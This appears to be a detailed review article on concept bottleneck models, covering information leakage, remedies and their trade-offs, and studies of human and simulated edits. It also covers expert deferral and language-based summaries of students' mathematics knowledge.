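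In their experiments, leakage came from several design choices, including giving the concepts too little weight in training and using concept values that can hold more information than a yes or no. Giving the concepts more weight reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and giving them too much made training fail.

An incomplete list of concepts is harder to fix. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the list doesn't include this. During training, the model can then learn to encode signs of spread in its value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would also alter this hidden information, and the recommendation would change for a reason unrelated to the grade.

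### Removing the leak, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to round each concept value to 0 or 1 before passing it to the predictor. In the bird example, 0.95 and 0.70 both become 1, which removes the leak but also leaves the predictor no way to tell the species apart.

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured that effect on the bird photographs and on a set of 50 kinds of animals, with both full and shortened concept lists. They compared yes-or-no models with their own model, which has an extra, unnamed channel from the image to the predictor.

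| Share of cases classified correctly, before edits | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no concepts only | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| With an extra channel | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| Simple predictor given the true concept values | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

Using strict yes-or-no values lowered accuracy by almost nothing with the full lists, but by more than 20 percentage points with the short ones. Rounding doesn't completely solve the problem either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together capture a surprising amount of information about the digit images.

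A second remedy keeps graded values but penalises extra information during training. Almudévar and colleagues set a target for each entry's raw score, 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent", and penalise departures from it. Birds of both species would then get about the same score for a striped chest, and an editor would know which number to enter. On the object images, the strongest penalty removed all measurable information about position, and accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. On bird photographs with more than half of the attribute groups withheld, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. The researchers don't consider this a defect, because the lost accuracy had depended on information outside the concepts. With weak or medium penalties, their models gained more from edits than the other models they tested.

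Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, report gains where Almudévar and colleagues found losses. They penalised the information that concept values hold about the input, in six families of models. On the bird photographs, accuracy rose in every family, for example from 70.8% to 72.7% in a jointly trained model with graded values. On a more varied set of objects, accuracy for the same kind of model rose from 79.7% to 86.0%. Results on the animals were mixed. With the penalty, accuracy rose steadily as the experimenters corrected more groups of concepts, whereas jointly trained models without it became less accurate partway through.

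The difference probably lies in the concept lists. Almudévar and colleagues deliberately withheld attributes that the task needed, so a model without leakage had to lose accuracy, while Galliamov and colleagues used fuller lists. The evidence that the second penalty reduces leakage is also weaker than the evidence that it helps edits, because the leakage evidence relies on the Oracle Impurity Score and a related measure, both of which Parisini and colleagues found unreliable. Galliamov and colleagues also found that some unpenalised models retained less information about the input than the penalised ones, so the penalty may not work the way it was designed to.

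A third remedy, the extra channel in the table, gives the missing information a place of its own, so the named entries are less likely to carry it. But as Koh and colleagues pointed out, correcting a concept leaves the extra channel unchanged. If that channel is wide, the model can rely on it entirely. When Marcou and colleagues gave their bird model 500 extra units and no special training for edits, correcting the 22 concepts barely changed its accuracy, though edits still worked with 20 extra units.

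They made two changes to deal with this. During training, they added a loss for wrong answers given after all the concepts had been set to their true values, which kept edits effective even with 500 units. They also let an edit update the channel. The model learns how each unit's score varies with each concept's score, and shifts the units when someone corrects a concept. With one concept and one unit, the rule is:

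shift in the unit = (covariance of unit and concept ÷ variance of concept) × shift in the concept

With a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1, raising the concept's score by 2 raises the unit's score by 1. With all 22 bird concepts corrected, the model got more than 90% right, above the 84.9% in the table for the true values alone. But the update does little if the model estimates only a weak link between a unit and a concept.

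### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. An accurate model therefore needs some information to reach the predictor by another route, and the useful question is how to let it through without spoiling edits.

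He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the model preserves whatever the input reveals about the answer beyond the concepts. The second, localisation, is that information about each concept sits in the part of the summary that editing that concept changes. A benign version of the bird model would store bill shape in a separate number and use it to tell A from B. The value for "striped chest" would be about the same for both species, and setting it to 1 would do no harm.

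These conditions describe the summary, but the predictor must also use it properly. In practice, Espinosa Zarlenga requires that an edit not overwrite the numbers that hold the leaked information, and that training penalise wrong answers given when every concept has its true value. Marcou and colleagues took their training loss from the second requirement.

His main test used the bird photographs with 22 concepts and a model that had 500 unlabelled units alongside those concepts. When trained with a heavy penalty on errors after full correction, this model identified 73.3% of the birds before any edits. An independently trained model without the extra units identified 47.6%. Both models predicted the concepts about equally well, and edits improved both.

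He then identified the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky model shared 4.3 of its five with the strict model, although it had 522 inputs in total. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5. Without the penalty, the leaky model shared only 2.0.

Espinosa Zarlenga does not say that leakage is always harmless. Several leaky models in his tests hardly responded to edits until he added the penalty. He has no direct way to enforce localisation, but hypothesises that it will emerge because training tends to favour simple solutions.

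His response to the objection that leaky models are harder to understand is less convincing. He points out that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions, and that a partial explanation is still useful. But a strict model's prediction follows entirely from the concepts it shows, even when the prediction is wrong. In the biopsy example, a benign leak could give the doctor a better recommendation and let her correct the tumour grade safely, but she would still not learn that the recommendation depended on signs that the cancer had spread.

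### Correcting some entries but not others

Penalising a model for errors it makes after its summary is fully corrected prepares it for an editor who checks everything. In October 2026, Verghese, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues studied what happens when the editor stops partway. They call an edit harmful if it raises the average task loss above its level before any edits.

They first prove that the two conditions for benign leakage do not guarantee safe edits. Even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely, a correct edit can do arbitrarily large damage to the prediction. The predictor learns from combinations of concept values and extra information, including the encoder's mistakes, and an edit can break up a combination that the predictor depends on.

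Suppose a knee model's encoder always misses spurs in patients with dense bone, and an extra channel registers the density. The predictor can learn that "no spurs, dense bone" means severe arthritis. The encoder never produces "spurs, dense bone", so the predictor is never trained on that pair. If a radiologist correctly adds the spurs, the predictor receives the pair for the first time, and its training does not determine what it will predict.

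Training on fully corrected summaries would cover this case if spurs were the only concept. With 50 concepts, a radiologist who corrects three leaves a mixture of true and predicted values that may not have appeared in the predictor's training data. This can happen even when the list of concepts is complete, if someone corrects one concept and leaves a closely related one wrong.

Verghese and colleagues therefore added a second penalty. During training, they correct a random set of concepts, then one more, and penalise any resulting increase in the loss. They tested both penalties on artificial data with five known concepts and between two and fifteen hidden ones, so they could check all 120 orders for correcting the five. Without either penalty, 84% of the orders were harmful at some point. The first penalty, for errors after full correction, prevented harm once all five concepts were corrected,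 but harm along the way persisted. Adding the second reduced the worst harm along the way by up to 99.7%.

For the bird photographs, they drew 80 different lists of 50 concepts, trained three models on each list, and followed 512 random orders of correction:

| Penalty in training | Change in loss after all 50 corrections | Orders with a harmful step |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.0198 | not given here |
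| Errors after full correction | −0.0019 | 91.2% |
| Both | not given here | 51.4% |

The first penalty made full correction safe on average, but in nine out of ten editing orders, predictions were still worse at some point than with no edits. The second penalty cut that proportion of orders to about half. Accuracy before edits stayed at about 78% in all three models, although the concept values became slightly less accurate.

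These percentages count any increase in loss, however small. With the first penalty alone, the largest increase along an order averaged 0.0054, and with both it averaged 0.0004, so most of the harmful steps were slight. The experiment also used labels for individual photographs, which contain crowdworkers' mistakes, so some of the "corrections" may have been wrong. The order of edits was random, whereas a real editor would start with the entries that looked most doubtful or most important.

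### Edits on unfamiliar inputs

An expert's help should be most valuable when the input differs from the training data, as with a noisy X-ray that a radiologist can still read. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found that leaky models can fail in this situation. They trained models on six image tasks, including bird and animal tasks with full and shortened concept lists. They then added black and white specks to the test images, altering at most 10% of the values, and made oracle edits to randomly chosen concepts.

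With every concept corrected, ordinary concept bottleneck models were as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because the edits had replaced every number that came from the noisy image with a fixed value. Concept embedding models did not recover even then, because an edit to such a model only chooses between two vectors that both come from the noisy image. The noise corrupts the leaked information that helps on clean images, and this corrupted information stays in the summary after the edit. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

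They propose that, after an edit, a model should at minimum be as accurate on any kind of input as the best possible classifier that knows only the corrected concepts. If it is less accurate than that, the user would do better to ignore the image and predict from the corrections alone.

The paper's own model, MixCEM, splits each vector into a fixed part, the same for every image, and a part computed from the image. It multiplies the image-based part by 1 − H(p), where p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) is its entropy in bits. The model keeps about 92% of the image-based part at p = 0.99, 53% at p = 0.9, and none at p = 0.5. Noise tends to make the encoder less certain, which shrinks the image-based part. Training also drops image-based parts at random and penalises wrong answers that the model gives using only the fixed parts and the true concepts.

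On noisy animal images with the shortened list, MixCEM was up to about 48% more accurate after edits than a concept embedding model. It was also more accurate after edits on blurred and low-resolution images. MixCEM met the minimum standard in most tests. The main exception was CIFAR-10, a set of images of everyday objects and animals with machine-made concept labels. On clean images before edits, MixCEM was at worst about 2% less accurate than the best concept-based model.

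Editing did not always bring MixCEM's accuracy back to its level on clean images, particularly with a shortened list of concepts. Noise can also hide a concept from both the expert and the encoder. The expert then can't enter the correct value, and some of the corrupted information may still reach the predictor.

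## When people do the editing: skin lesions, blackjack, emails and sparrows

Nearly all the edits described so far were simulated, usually as oracle edits, and researchers still work this way. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), a paper on cancer imaging, reports that correcting every wrong concept improved diagnosis, but it leaves tests with radiologists to future work. Two research projects have let people do the editing. Many of their participants made no edits, and the edits that people did make helped less reliably than oracle edits.

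### Skin specialists and card players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, ran two studies. In the first, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each looked at ten photographs of skin lesions and had to tell malignant melanoma, a dangerous cancer, from seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model gave values for 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and predicted whether the lesion was malignant. It was right on 88.5% of its test images but on only 70% of those in the study. Participants could change each concept's value with a slider from 0 to 1, and the prediction updated at once. Half of them also saw saliency maps of the photographs.

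In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of blackjack, the first without help. The model used a picture of the cards to fill in concepts such as the player's total and the dealer's first card. It then suggested a move, which counted as right if it matched a published strategy guide.

Furby and colleagues used two versions of this model. The accurate one got 99.8% of the concepts and 98.9% of the moves right. They weakened the other by training it on cards with a different design for the aces and sevens. It still got 96.4% of the concepts right, but only 81.3% of the moves. For each version, one group of players saw only the suggested move, a second also saw the concepts, a third could also edit them, and a fourth had saliency maps as well.

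Seven of the 12 skin specialists edited at least one concept, as did 23 of the 52 players who had sliders. To find out why people edited, Furby and colleagues sorted the edits into two kinds. They counted an edit as an error correction if the person changed that concept only once for the case and left it within 0.1 of either end of the slider. They counted all other edits as exploring how the model responds.

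| | Edits | Corrections | Exploration | Edits that changed the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 93 | 48 | 45 | 14 |
| Blackjack, accurate model | 84 | 11 | 73 | 13 |
| Blackjack, weaker model | 159 | 72 | 87 | 16 |

The sorting is rough, because a doctor who was fairly sure of a feature and set it to 0.85 would count as exploring. Bogani and colleagues also object that a slider makes little sense for a fact that is either true or false, such as whether the dealer's card is worth ten. Still, the pattern is believable. Players with the accurate model had almost nothing to correct and mostly explored. People edited less as the sessions went on, except where the blackjack model had a concept wrong. Players in that case kept making about two edits per case, so they were noticing errors.

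### Better entries without better predictions

The skin specialists' edits mostly made the concept values more accurate, but they did not make the model's diagnoses more accurate. With the accurate blackjack model, edits made the suggested moves worse, which is unsurprising because nearly every entry was already right and most changes were experiments. Editing improved the model's moves, or at least left them as accurate, only with the weaker blackjack model.

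Furby and colleagues think that people and models weigh concepts differently. A doctor may correct the entry that matters most to her diagnosis, but if the predictor gives that entry almost no weight, the list of concepts becomes more accurate without changing the prediction. The same could happen to a blackjack player whose strategy differs from the guide's. Few edits changed a prediction, 14 of 93 in the skin study, which fits this account. So does earlier research they cite, in which a model performed worse with concepts people had picked out than with those it had identified itself.

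The account is plausible, but the studies don't establish it. About half the edits to the skin model were exploratory, so they shouldn't be expected to improve a diagnosis. The predictor may also have handled some edited values badly, as the leaky models did. Oracle edits on the same ten photographs would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Furby and colleagues report none.

In practice, people's own decisions matter more than the model's predictions after an edit. Skin specialists who edited got 78.6% of the diagnoses right, and those who didn't got 78.0%. With 12 participants, we can conclude very little from this difference. The study also had no group working without the model, so we can't tell whether the model helped.

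The blackjack results point in different directions for the two models. These are the players' own accuracies in the groups without saliency maps:

| | Accurate model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Saw only the suggested move | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Also saw the concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Could edit, but did not | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Edited | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Editors did best with the weaker model and worst with the accurate one. Each group had only 13 people before the split between editors and non-editors. Furby and colleagues found a statistically significant benefit from showing the concepts, but not from editing.

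They also suggest that editing helped the skin specialists trust the model by about the right amount. When a specialist had edited a concept for a photograph, their diagnosis matched the model's first prediction 66% of the time, close to the model's 70% accuracy. On the other photographs, the two matched 82% of the time, which Furby and colleagues read as too much trust. But a specialist who already disagrees with the model has more reason to edit, so the disagreement may have caused the editing rather than resulted from it.

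### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 705 participants recruited online. In one study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided whether the bird in a photograph was a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Each person judged ten items and got no feedback. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about eight and wrong about two.

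They assigned people to four levels of support. One group worked alone, a second saw the model's answer, and a third also saw six concepts, shown as blue boxes if the model had detected them and grey boxes if not. The fourth group could also click a box to switch the concept on or off and see whether the model's answer changed. The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request", and the sparrow concepts included "white throat" and "striped chest".

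| Share of items classified correctly | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

In the email study, people with any of the three kinds of support did better than people working alone. In the sparrow study, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without support. The three supported groups did not differ significantly from one another in either study. On average, then, letting people edit the concepts added almost nothing beyond showing them the concepts.

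Seeing the concepts helped people resist some of the model's mistakes about emails. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for people who also saw the concepts but could not change them.

People in the editing group mostly edited in the right places. With emails, they changed 22% of the entries that the dataset counted as wrong and 9% of those it counted as right. With sparrows, the figures were 33% and 5%. The instructions asked people to fix the concepts even when they agreed with the model's answer, but two thirds of the wrong sparrow entries were left unchanged. About a third of the group never edited anything (31 of 87 people with emails and 30 of 86 with sparrows).

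Editing showed a benefit only with the sparrows, and only among people who made edits. They classified 88% of the photographs correctly when they edited at least one concept, compared with 79% of photographs for which nobody edited a concept. With emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. When Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never edited, the sparrow group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the 79% among people who saw only the model's answer.

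### Were the editors simply trying harder?

That last comparison is no longer randomized, because the researchers removed the people who ignored the controls from the editing group but could not remove equally passive people from the other groups. Judging from the figures, people who could edit but never did got about 77% of the sparrows right, slightly below the group that saw only the model's answer. They may have done worse because they didn't edit, or because they were less careful to begin with.

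Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this problem but doubt that it explains the whole result. They argue that if editors were simply more motivated, leaving out the non-editors should have produced a similar improvement with emails, and it did not.

Their supplementary figures make this reply less convincing. In the email study, the editing group's odds of a right answer (the number of right answers for each wrong one) were 1.65 times those of people without support. Leaving out the non-editors raised this ratio to 2.04. In the sparrow study, the same step raised it from 1.98 to 2.69. Editors therefore seem to have outperformed non-editors in both studies, even though editing concepts brought no visible benefit in the email study. The email difference is smaller and could be chance, but some of the sparrow gain probably reflects who chose to edit. A trial that required a randomly chosen group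 to check every entry would give a clearer answer.

Everyone in the sparrow study saw three example photographs of each species, but only the groups that saw concepts also got a list of the six features and the species that each one suggests. Some of their lead over people without support may come from this list, which helps people tell the birds apart, rather than from the concept values for each photograph.

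Exclusions probably had the opposite effect, making the benefit of support look smaller than it is. The researchers excluded 38% of the people recruited for the sparrow study, mostly for failing attention checks, and two thirds of those failures were in the group without support. The people left in that group may therefore have been unusually careful.

### What separates the two tasks

Bogani and colleagues chose the tasks to differ in two ways. The first is how sure people are of their own answers. Most people have seen many suspicious emails, but few can identify a sparrow. Participants gave the highest confidence rating for 25% of the emails but only 12% of the birds. Someone who feels sure that an email is fraudulent has little reason to study or correct the model's concepts.

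The tasks also differ in how objectively a person can check an entry. A striped chest is visible, and the researchers used only photographs that clearly showed all the relevant parts of the bird. Whether an email has an "operational tone" is more a matter of opinion. When two of the researchers independently judged every entry for the study items, they agreed on 90% of the sparrow entries but only 74% of the email entries. The dataset's email labels came from language models that had seen examples from experts. An edit that the study counted as a mistake may therefore have been a reasonable reading of the email.

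The supplementary results also show that editing could help the sparrow model much more than the email model. The email model classified 92.3% of its test emails correctly with its own concept values and only 93% with the dataset's true values, so even perfect edits could have corrected very few of its mistakes. For the sparrows, true values raised accuracy from 81.4% to 100%, partly because the researchers had chosen six concepts whose labels differ between the two species. Since the tasks differ in all these ways at once, the two studies can't show which difference mattered most.

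Furby and colleagues describe a system that recommended documents based on concepts describing a user's interests and let users edit those concepts. The users' edits improved the accuracy of the recommendations by 20% to 47%. This fits the idea that editing works best when people can judge the entries reliably, since users know their own interests best.

Editing also affected what people thought of the model. In both of Bogani and colleagues' studies, people who edited were less inclined than people who saw only the system's answers to agree that it could outperform a novice, perhaps because they had seen more of its mistakes. Wrong concepts may also make people reject a right answer. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow study, people who could see the concepts but not change them seemed less likely to follow a correct prediction when more of its concepts were wrong. People who could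 edit showed no such tendency. The evidence is thin, because no photograph had more than two wrong concepts.

### The editor who is unsure

Bogani and colleagues kept the interface simple by letting people switch a concept only fully on or fully off. People who were unsure had no way to show it. Sliders let people express doubt, but the predictor then has to handle values such as 0.7.

Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, were early to study this problem. They first simulated unsure editors on chest X-rays and on a task of adding handwritten digits. Models trained only on definite labels gained much less from edits when the editor was even mildly unsure.

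They then used the doubts of real people. The crowdworkers who labelled the standard bird photographs had also marked how sure they were, as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". To use these marks in an edit, a researcher has to decide what number "probably" stands for, and the results could change dramatically with that choice. The results also depended on which alternatives the doubt covered. Someone who says a beak is "probably" dagger-shaped may think it could be pointed but be certain that it isn't rounded. A fair record of that would be 70% for dagger-shaped, 30% for pointed and 0% for rounded. Spreading the doubt over every possible shape made the edits much less useful.

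To get more detail, Collins and colleagues built an interface in which people select the plausible options and drag a bar to show how likely each one is. They recruited 89 people, who each described two birds using 28 groups of concepts, making 4,984 judgements in total. About half the photographs were ones that the models usually got wrong.

Most people's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that features they rated at 70% were present about 70% of the time, but a few people's were far off. People generally gave unlikely features too low a probability and likely ones too high, often rounding to 0 or 100. The researchers measured calibration against labels based on the typical features of each species, so some apparent errors may have been accurate descriptions of an unusual photograph.

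When they used these judgements as edits, some corrected a wrong prediction and others made a right one wrong. Training the model on uncertain labels helped it handle such edits, but too much uncertainty in training made it worse. The safety of entering an honest "70%" therefore depends on whether the model has learned to use such values.

### The editor who is wrong

A confident mistake is harder to handle, because nothing in the entry indicates doubt. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, deliberately entered wrong values for randomly chosen concepts. A few such mistakes reduced accuracy only a little in models trained on clean labels, but much more in models trained on labels that contained errors.

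Bad training labels also limited how much correct edits could help. Park and colleagues flipped a share of the yes-or-no concept labels for the bird photographs before training. With clean labels, the model identified 74.3% of the birds before any edits and 99.8% after full correction. With 40% of the labels flipped, full correction brought it to only 53.1%, because the predictor had learned the wrong weights. For Le Conte's sparrow, for example, "grey back" was one of the most influential concepts after training on clean labels but had almost no influence after training on flipped ones.

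One response is to have the model defer to a person only where the person is likely to do better. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) let the model mark each concept as "present" or "absent" or defer to an expert, and it can also defer on the final answer. The model learns when to defer from cases that record both the true value and the expert's answer.

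Their scheme assigns a cost to each outcome. A wrong value from the model costs 1. Asking the expert costs λ, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the expert's time, plus another 1 if the expert is wrong. The model should therefore ask when

λ + chance that the expert is wrong < chance that the model is wrong

Suppose λ is 0.05 and the model has a 12% chance of being wrong about a striped chest. If the expert would be wrong 4% of the time, the average penalty is 0.09 for deferring to the expert and 0.12 for not deferring, so the model should defer. If the expert would be wrong 10% of the time, the average penalty for deferring rises to 0.15, and the model should keep its own value. Pugnana and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on how the model is built, minimising their training loss leads to the same choices as minimising the average penalty.

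This differs from ordinary editing in two ways. The person no longer has to find the errors, which most of Bogani and colleagues' participants did only some of the time. The model also allows for the person being wrong. *DeCoDe* (2025) points out that many systems that hand decisions to people treat them as a safe fallback, even though people's accuracy varies with their expertise and familiarity with the task.

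In one example, the model queried the simulated expert about five of the 112 concepts for a photograph of a sparrow partly hidden by grass. The expert got at least one wrong, but the answers still changed the prediction from the wrong species to the right one.

The results were less encouraging across the full set of bird photographs. Pugnana and colleagues simulated an expert who always knew the species but made mistakes about concepts. When the penalty for asking the expert was low, the model handed over nearly every species decision and was almost always right, so we learn little about editing from this case. When the penalty was higher, a model that could hand over concepts did no better than one that could hand over only the final answer. The researchers conclude that handing over concepts brings no advantage when the expert may be wrong about them.

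Handing over the final answer can also help when the list of concepts is incomplete. The researchers tested this on photographs of animals and vehicles, with a concept list that could not separate a deer from a cat. Correcting the concepts could not tell the two apart, but a person could name the animal from the photograph. The test used real people's answers for the final label and assumed a perfect expert for the concepts. When the model faced no penalty for asking a person, it reached 90.7% accuracy if it could hand over only concepts. A model that could also hand over the final answer reached 98.4%, while making about 82% of the final decisions itself.

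These experiments assume a single expert whose mistakes follow the same pattern in use as in the training data. A real radiologist might answer differently when tired, or when a question from the model makes them suspect that something is wrong. Pugnana and colleagues also penalize asking a person for a concept as much as asking for a final answer, although they expect concepts to be easier for people to supply.

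## A written summary of a student: editing prose instead of a list of concepts

The skin specialists in Furby and colleagues' study could change any of 22 concepts but could not add another. Editors can add new concepts to a summary written in ordinary sentences. In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (first posted in June 2025, revised in February 2026), Berthon and van der Schaar use such a summary to assess students' knowledge of school mathematics. The encoder and the predictor are both language models, and the predictor predicts from the summary alone whether the student will answer a new question correctly.

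### Training the writer

The encoder's input lists each question and whether the student got it right, but not what the student wrote. The encoder is instructed to write a concise summary with the information needed to predict the student's answer to any new question. The method assumes that the student's knowledge stays the same throughout, so it suits a single test or lesson better than a school year.

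Berthon and van der Schaar ran most of their experiments on 2,000 invented students doing arithmetic. Each student has mastered some of the four operations and may have misconceptions, such as forgetting to carry. A program generates the answers so that students always get a mastered operation right unless a misconception applies, and always get an unmastered one wrong. Because the researchers knew each student's true state, they could compare it with the summary, which nobody can do for a real child.

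When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, received a perfect summary of the student's true state, it predicted 98% of the answers correctly. Writing the summary is harder than predicting from it. When GPT-4o wrote the summary and Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller model, made the predictions, accuracy was 76.5%. When the models swapped roles, accuracy was 66.6%.

To train an encoder, they score each summary S with a reward:

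R(S) = φ(accuracy on past answers, accuracy on new answers, length of S, Ω(S))

The function φ combines the four parts, and Ω stands for any extra requirement, such as a section on misconceptions. The main training run used only the second part, so the reward was simply the share of 20 new questions that the predictor got right. For each student, the encoder writes five summaries, and training favours those that beat the group's average:

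advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the five summaries lead to 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17 correct predictions out of 20. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.07, so the best summary has an advantage of about 1.4 and the worst about −1.4. Training makes the best summary's wording more likely and the worst summary's wording less likely, while the predictor stays fixed.

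This worked best for students with three or more misconceptions, for whom training raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, from 74% to 82%. GPT-4o's accuracy for these students was 77%.

The reward depends on the predictions, not directly on whether each sentence in the summary is true. Training improved the descriptions of which operations a student had mastered, but it did not significantly change how many misconceptions the encoder found or how many it made up. In another run, the researchers rewarded summaries for containing the word "misconception". The share containing it rose from under 80% to over 95%, but that share doesn't measure whether the misconceptions were real.

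### What gets lost in the summary

Berthon and van der Schaar also compared how accurately seven language models predicted answers from the full record and from a summary, both for the invented students and for real ones from Eedi, an education platform. In nine of the 14 comparisons, using a summary lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points or improved it. The largest drop was seven points. GPT-5 got 87% right either way for the invented students. For the real students, it got 71% right from the full record and 68% from a summary.

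Some of these figures look better than they are. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on the invented students rose from 63% to 79% when it used a summary, but its AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.85. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a question the student will get right than to one the student will get wrong. The summary had therefore lost information, and accuracy was low without it because the model chose poorly between "yes" and "no".

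The Eedi students got about 68% of their questions right, so a model that always predicted "correct" would do about as well as GPT-5 with a summary. Training a predictor on GPT-5's summaries raised accuracy to 70%, with an AUC of 0.73. These summaries give the predictor some information about real students, but much less than the results for invented students suggest.

A teacher would most want a written summary to identify the student's misconceptions. To count how many the summaries identified, the researchers had GPT-5 compare them with the true states of 200 invented students, without telling it which model had written each summary. Gemma models found more misconceptions than GPT-4o and the Qwen models but also reported more false ones. GPT-5's own summaries found the most misconceptions and reported the fewest false ones, though GPT-5 may have favored summaries written in its own style.

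The paper shows the results for one student, number 1585, who had mastered all four operations but held four misconceptions. The judge gave 0 points for missing a misconception, 1 for hinting at it and 2 for stating it.

| Writer of the summary | Points for misconceptions (out of 8) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3 | 2 |
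| Gemma 3 27B | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5 7B raised no false alarms because it identified no misconceptions at all. For an editor, a false alarm may be less of a problem than a missed misconception, because the editor can check a specific claim but has no text to check when a misconception is left out.

GPT-5's summary lists four sums the student got wrong (3 + 8, 8 + 12, 6 + 15 and 15 + 8) without naming a pattern. All four require carrying. A teacher would probably notice this and could add it to the summary in one sentence.

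### Student 1474, line by line

Another invented student, number 1474, has mastered addition, subtraction and multiplication but not division. The student also has three misconceptions: failing any calculation with a 6, forgetting to carry in addition, and failing with negative numbers. Berthon and van der Schaar print their trained encoder's summary of this student, shortened in two places. The table compares this wording with the student's true state. The table's verdicts and suggested checks are not from the paper.

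| Wording in the summary | True state | Verdict | Evidence for a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "excels at addition" | Mastered, but forgets to carry | Mischaracterisation, because it overstates; carrying is an omission | Compare 8 + 5 with 12 + 3 |
| "Subtraction is a weakness" | Mastered | Mischaracterisation | Look at positive results, such as 12 − 5 |
| Errors "especially with negative results" | Fails with negative numbers | Accurate | Look at 5 − 12 |
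| Division "consistently incorrect" | Not mastered | Accurate | Any division |
| Difficulty multiplying by 6 | Fails every calculation with a 6 | Accurate, but addition and subtraction are an omission | Look at 6 + 2 and 9 − 6 |
| Difficulty multiplying by 7 | No such misconception | Mischaracterisation | Ask 7 × 3 and 7 × 8 |
| These are "occasionally missed" | Always wrong with a 6 | Mischaracterisation | Ask several questions with a 6 |

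The addition entry is less accurate than it looks. The dataset's additions use numbers from 0 to 15. If every pair is equally likely, this student gets about 36% of additions wrong, because 76 of the 256 possible sums require carrying and another 16 involve a 6. By the same calculation, the student gets 53% of subtractions wrong, nearly all because the result is negative. "Often producing incorrect answers" is therefore a fair description of the student's subtraction, but "a weakness" misidentifies the problem. A predictor that relies on it may wrongly predict that the student will fail 12 − 5, which the student always gets right.

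A teacher would not have the column of true states. The encoder saw 50 answers, or about a dozen per operation, and only two or three of the multiplications would normally involve a 6. A single wrong answer to 6 × 7 could explain why the summary mentions 7, though the paper doesn't show the record. The teacher can find out by asking the student a few more questions. She may also have the student's worksheet, where an answer of 3 to 8 + 5 would strongly suggest a forgotten carry, whereas the encoder was told only that the answer was wrong.

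After these checks, she could rewrite the summary to say that the student can't divide but adds, subtracts and multiplies correctly, except when a calculation includes a 6, a sum needs carrying or a subtraction has a negative result. The 98% accuracy with perfect summaries suggests that a strong predictor would predict accurately from this summary. Real students make slips and guess, so their records would support such firm statements less often.

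The paper also shows a report on the same student from NeuralCDM, an established type of model that estimates proficiency in each skill. The estimates are 0.59 for addition, 0.53 for subtraction, 0.76 for multiplication and 0.23 for division. No single correction to the subtraction figure would be right for both 12 − 5 and 5 − 12. The written summary gives the teacher more detail to correct, but GPT-5 predicted 87% of the invented students' answers correctly with written summaries, compared with 90% for NeuralCDM.

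### Adding a fact to the summary, or earlier

Berthon and van der Schaar suggest that a teacher who notices in class that a student struggles with negative numbers could add this to the summary. To test this in simulation, they removed every question about one operation from each invented student's record and had GPT-4o summarize the rest. They then inserted one true sentence about the missing operation, for example that the student had mastered addition apart from any misconceptions.

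The sentence raised accuracy from 74.9% to 79.1%, close to the 80% that GPT-4o reached with complete records. If the test questions were spread evenly over the four operations and the sentence helped only with the missing one, accuracy on that operation rose by about 17 points.

This was an oracle edit, since the sentence came from the known true state. It added missing information instead of correcting a mistake. None of the paper's experiments replaces a false sentence, such as the one about student 1474's subtraction, and no teachers took part.

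In a second experiment, the researchers supplied two misconceptions for each student during training, either to the encoder along with the answers or directly to the predictor as part of the summary. They then tested both systems without these extra facts.

| Where the facts went during training | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder's input | 80.2% | 84.0% |
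| Summary | 79.4% | 79.9% |

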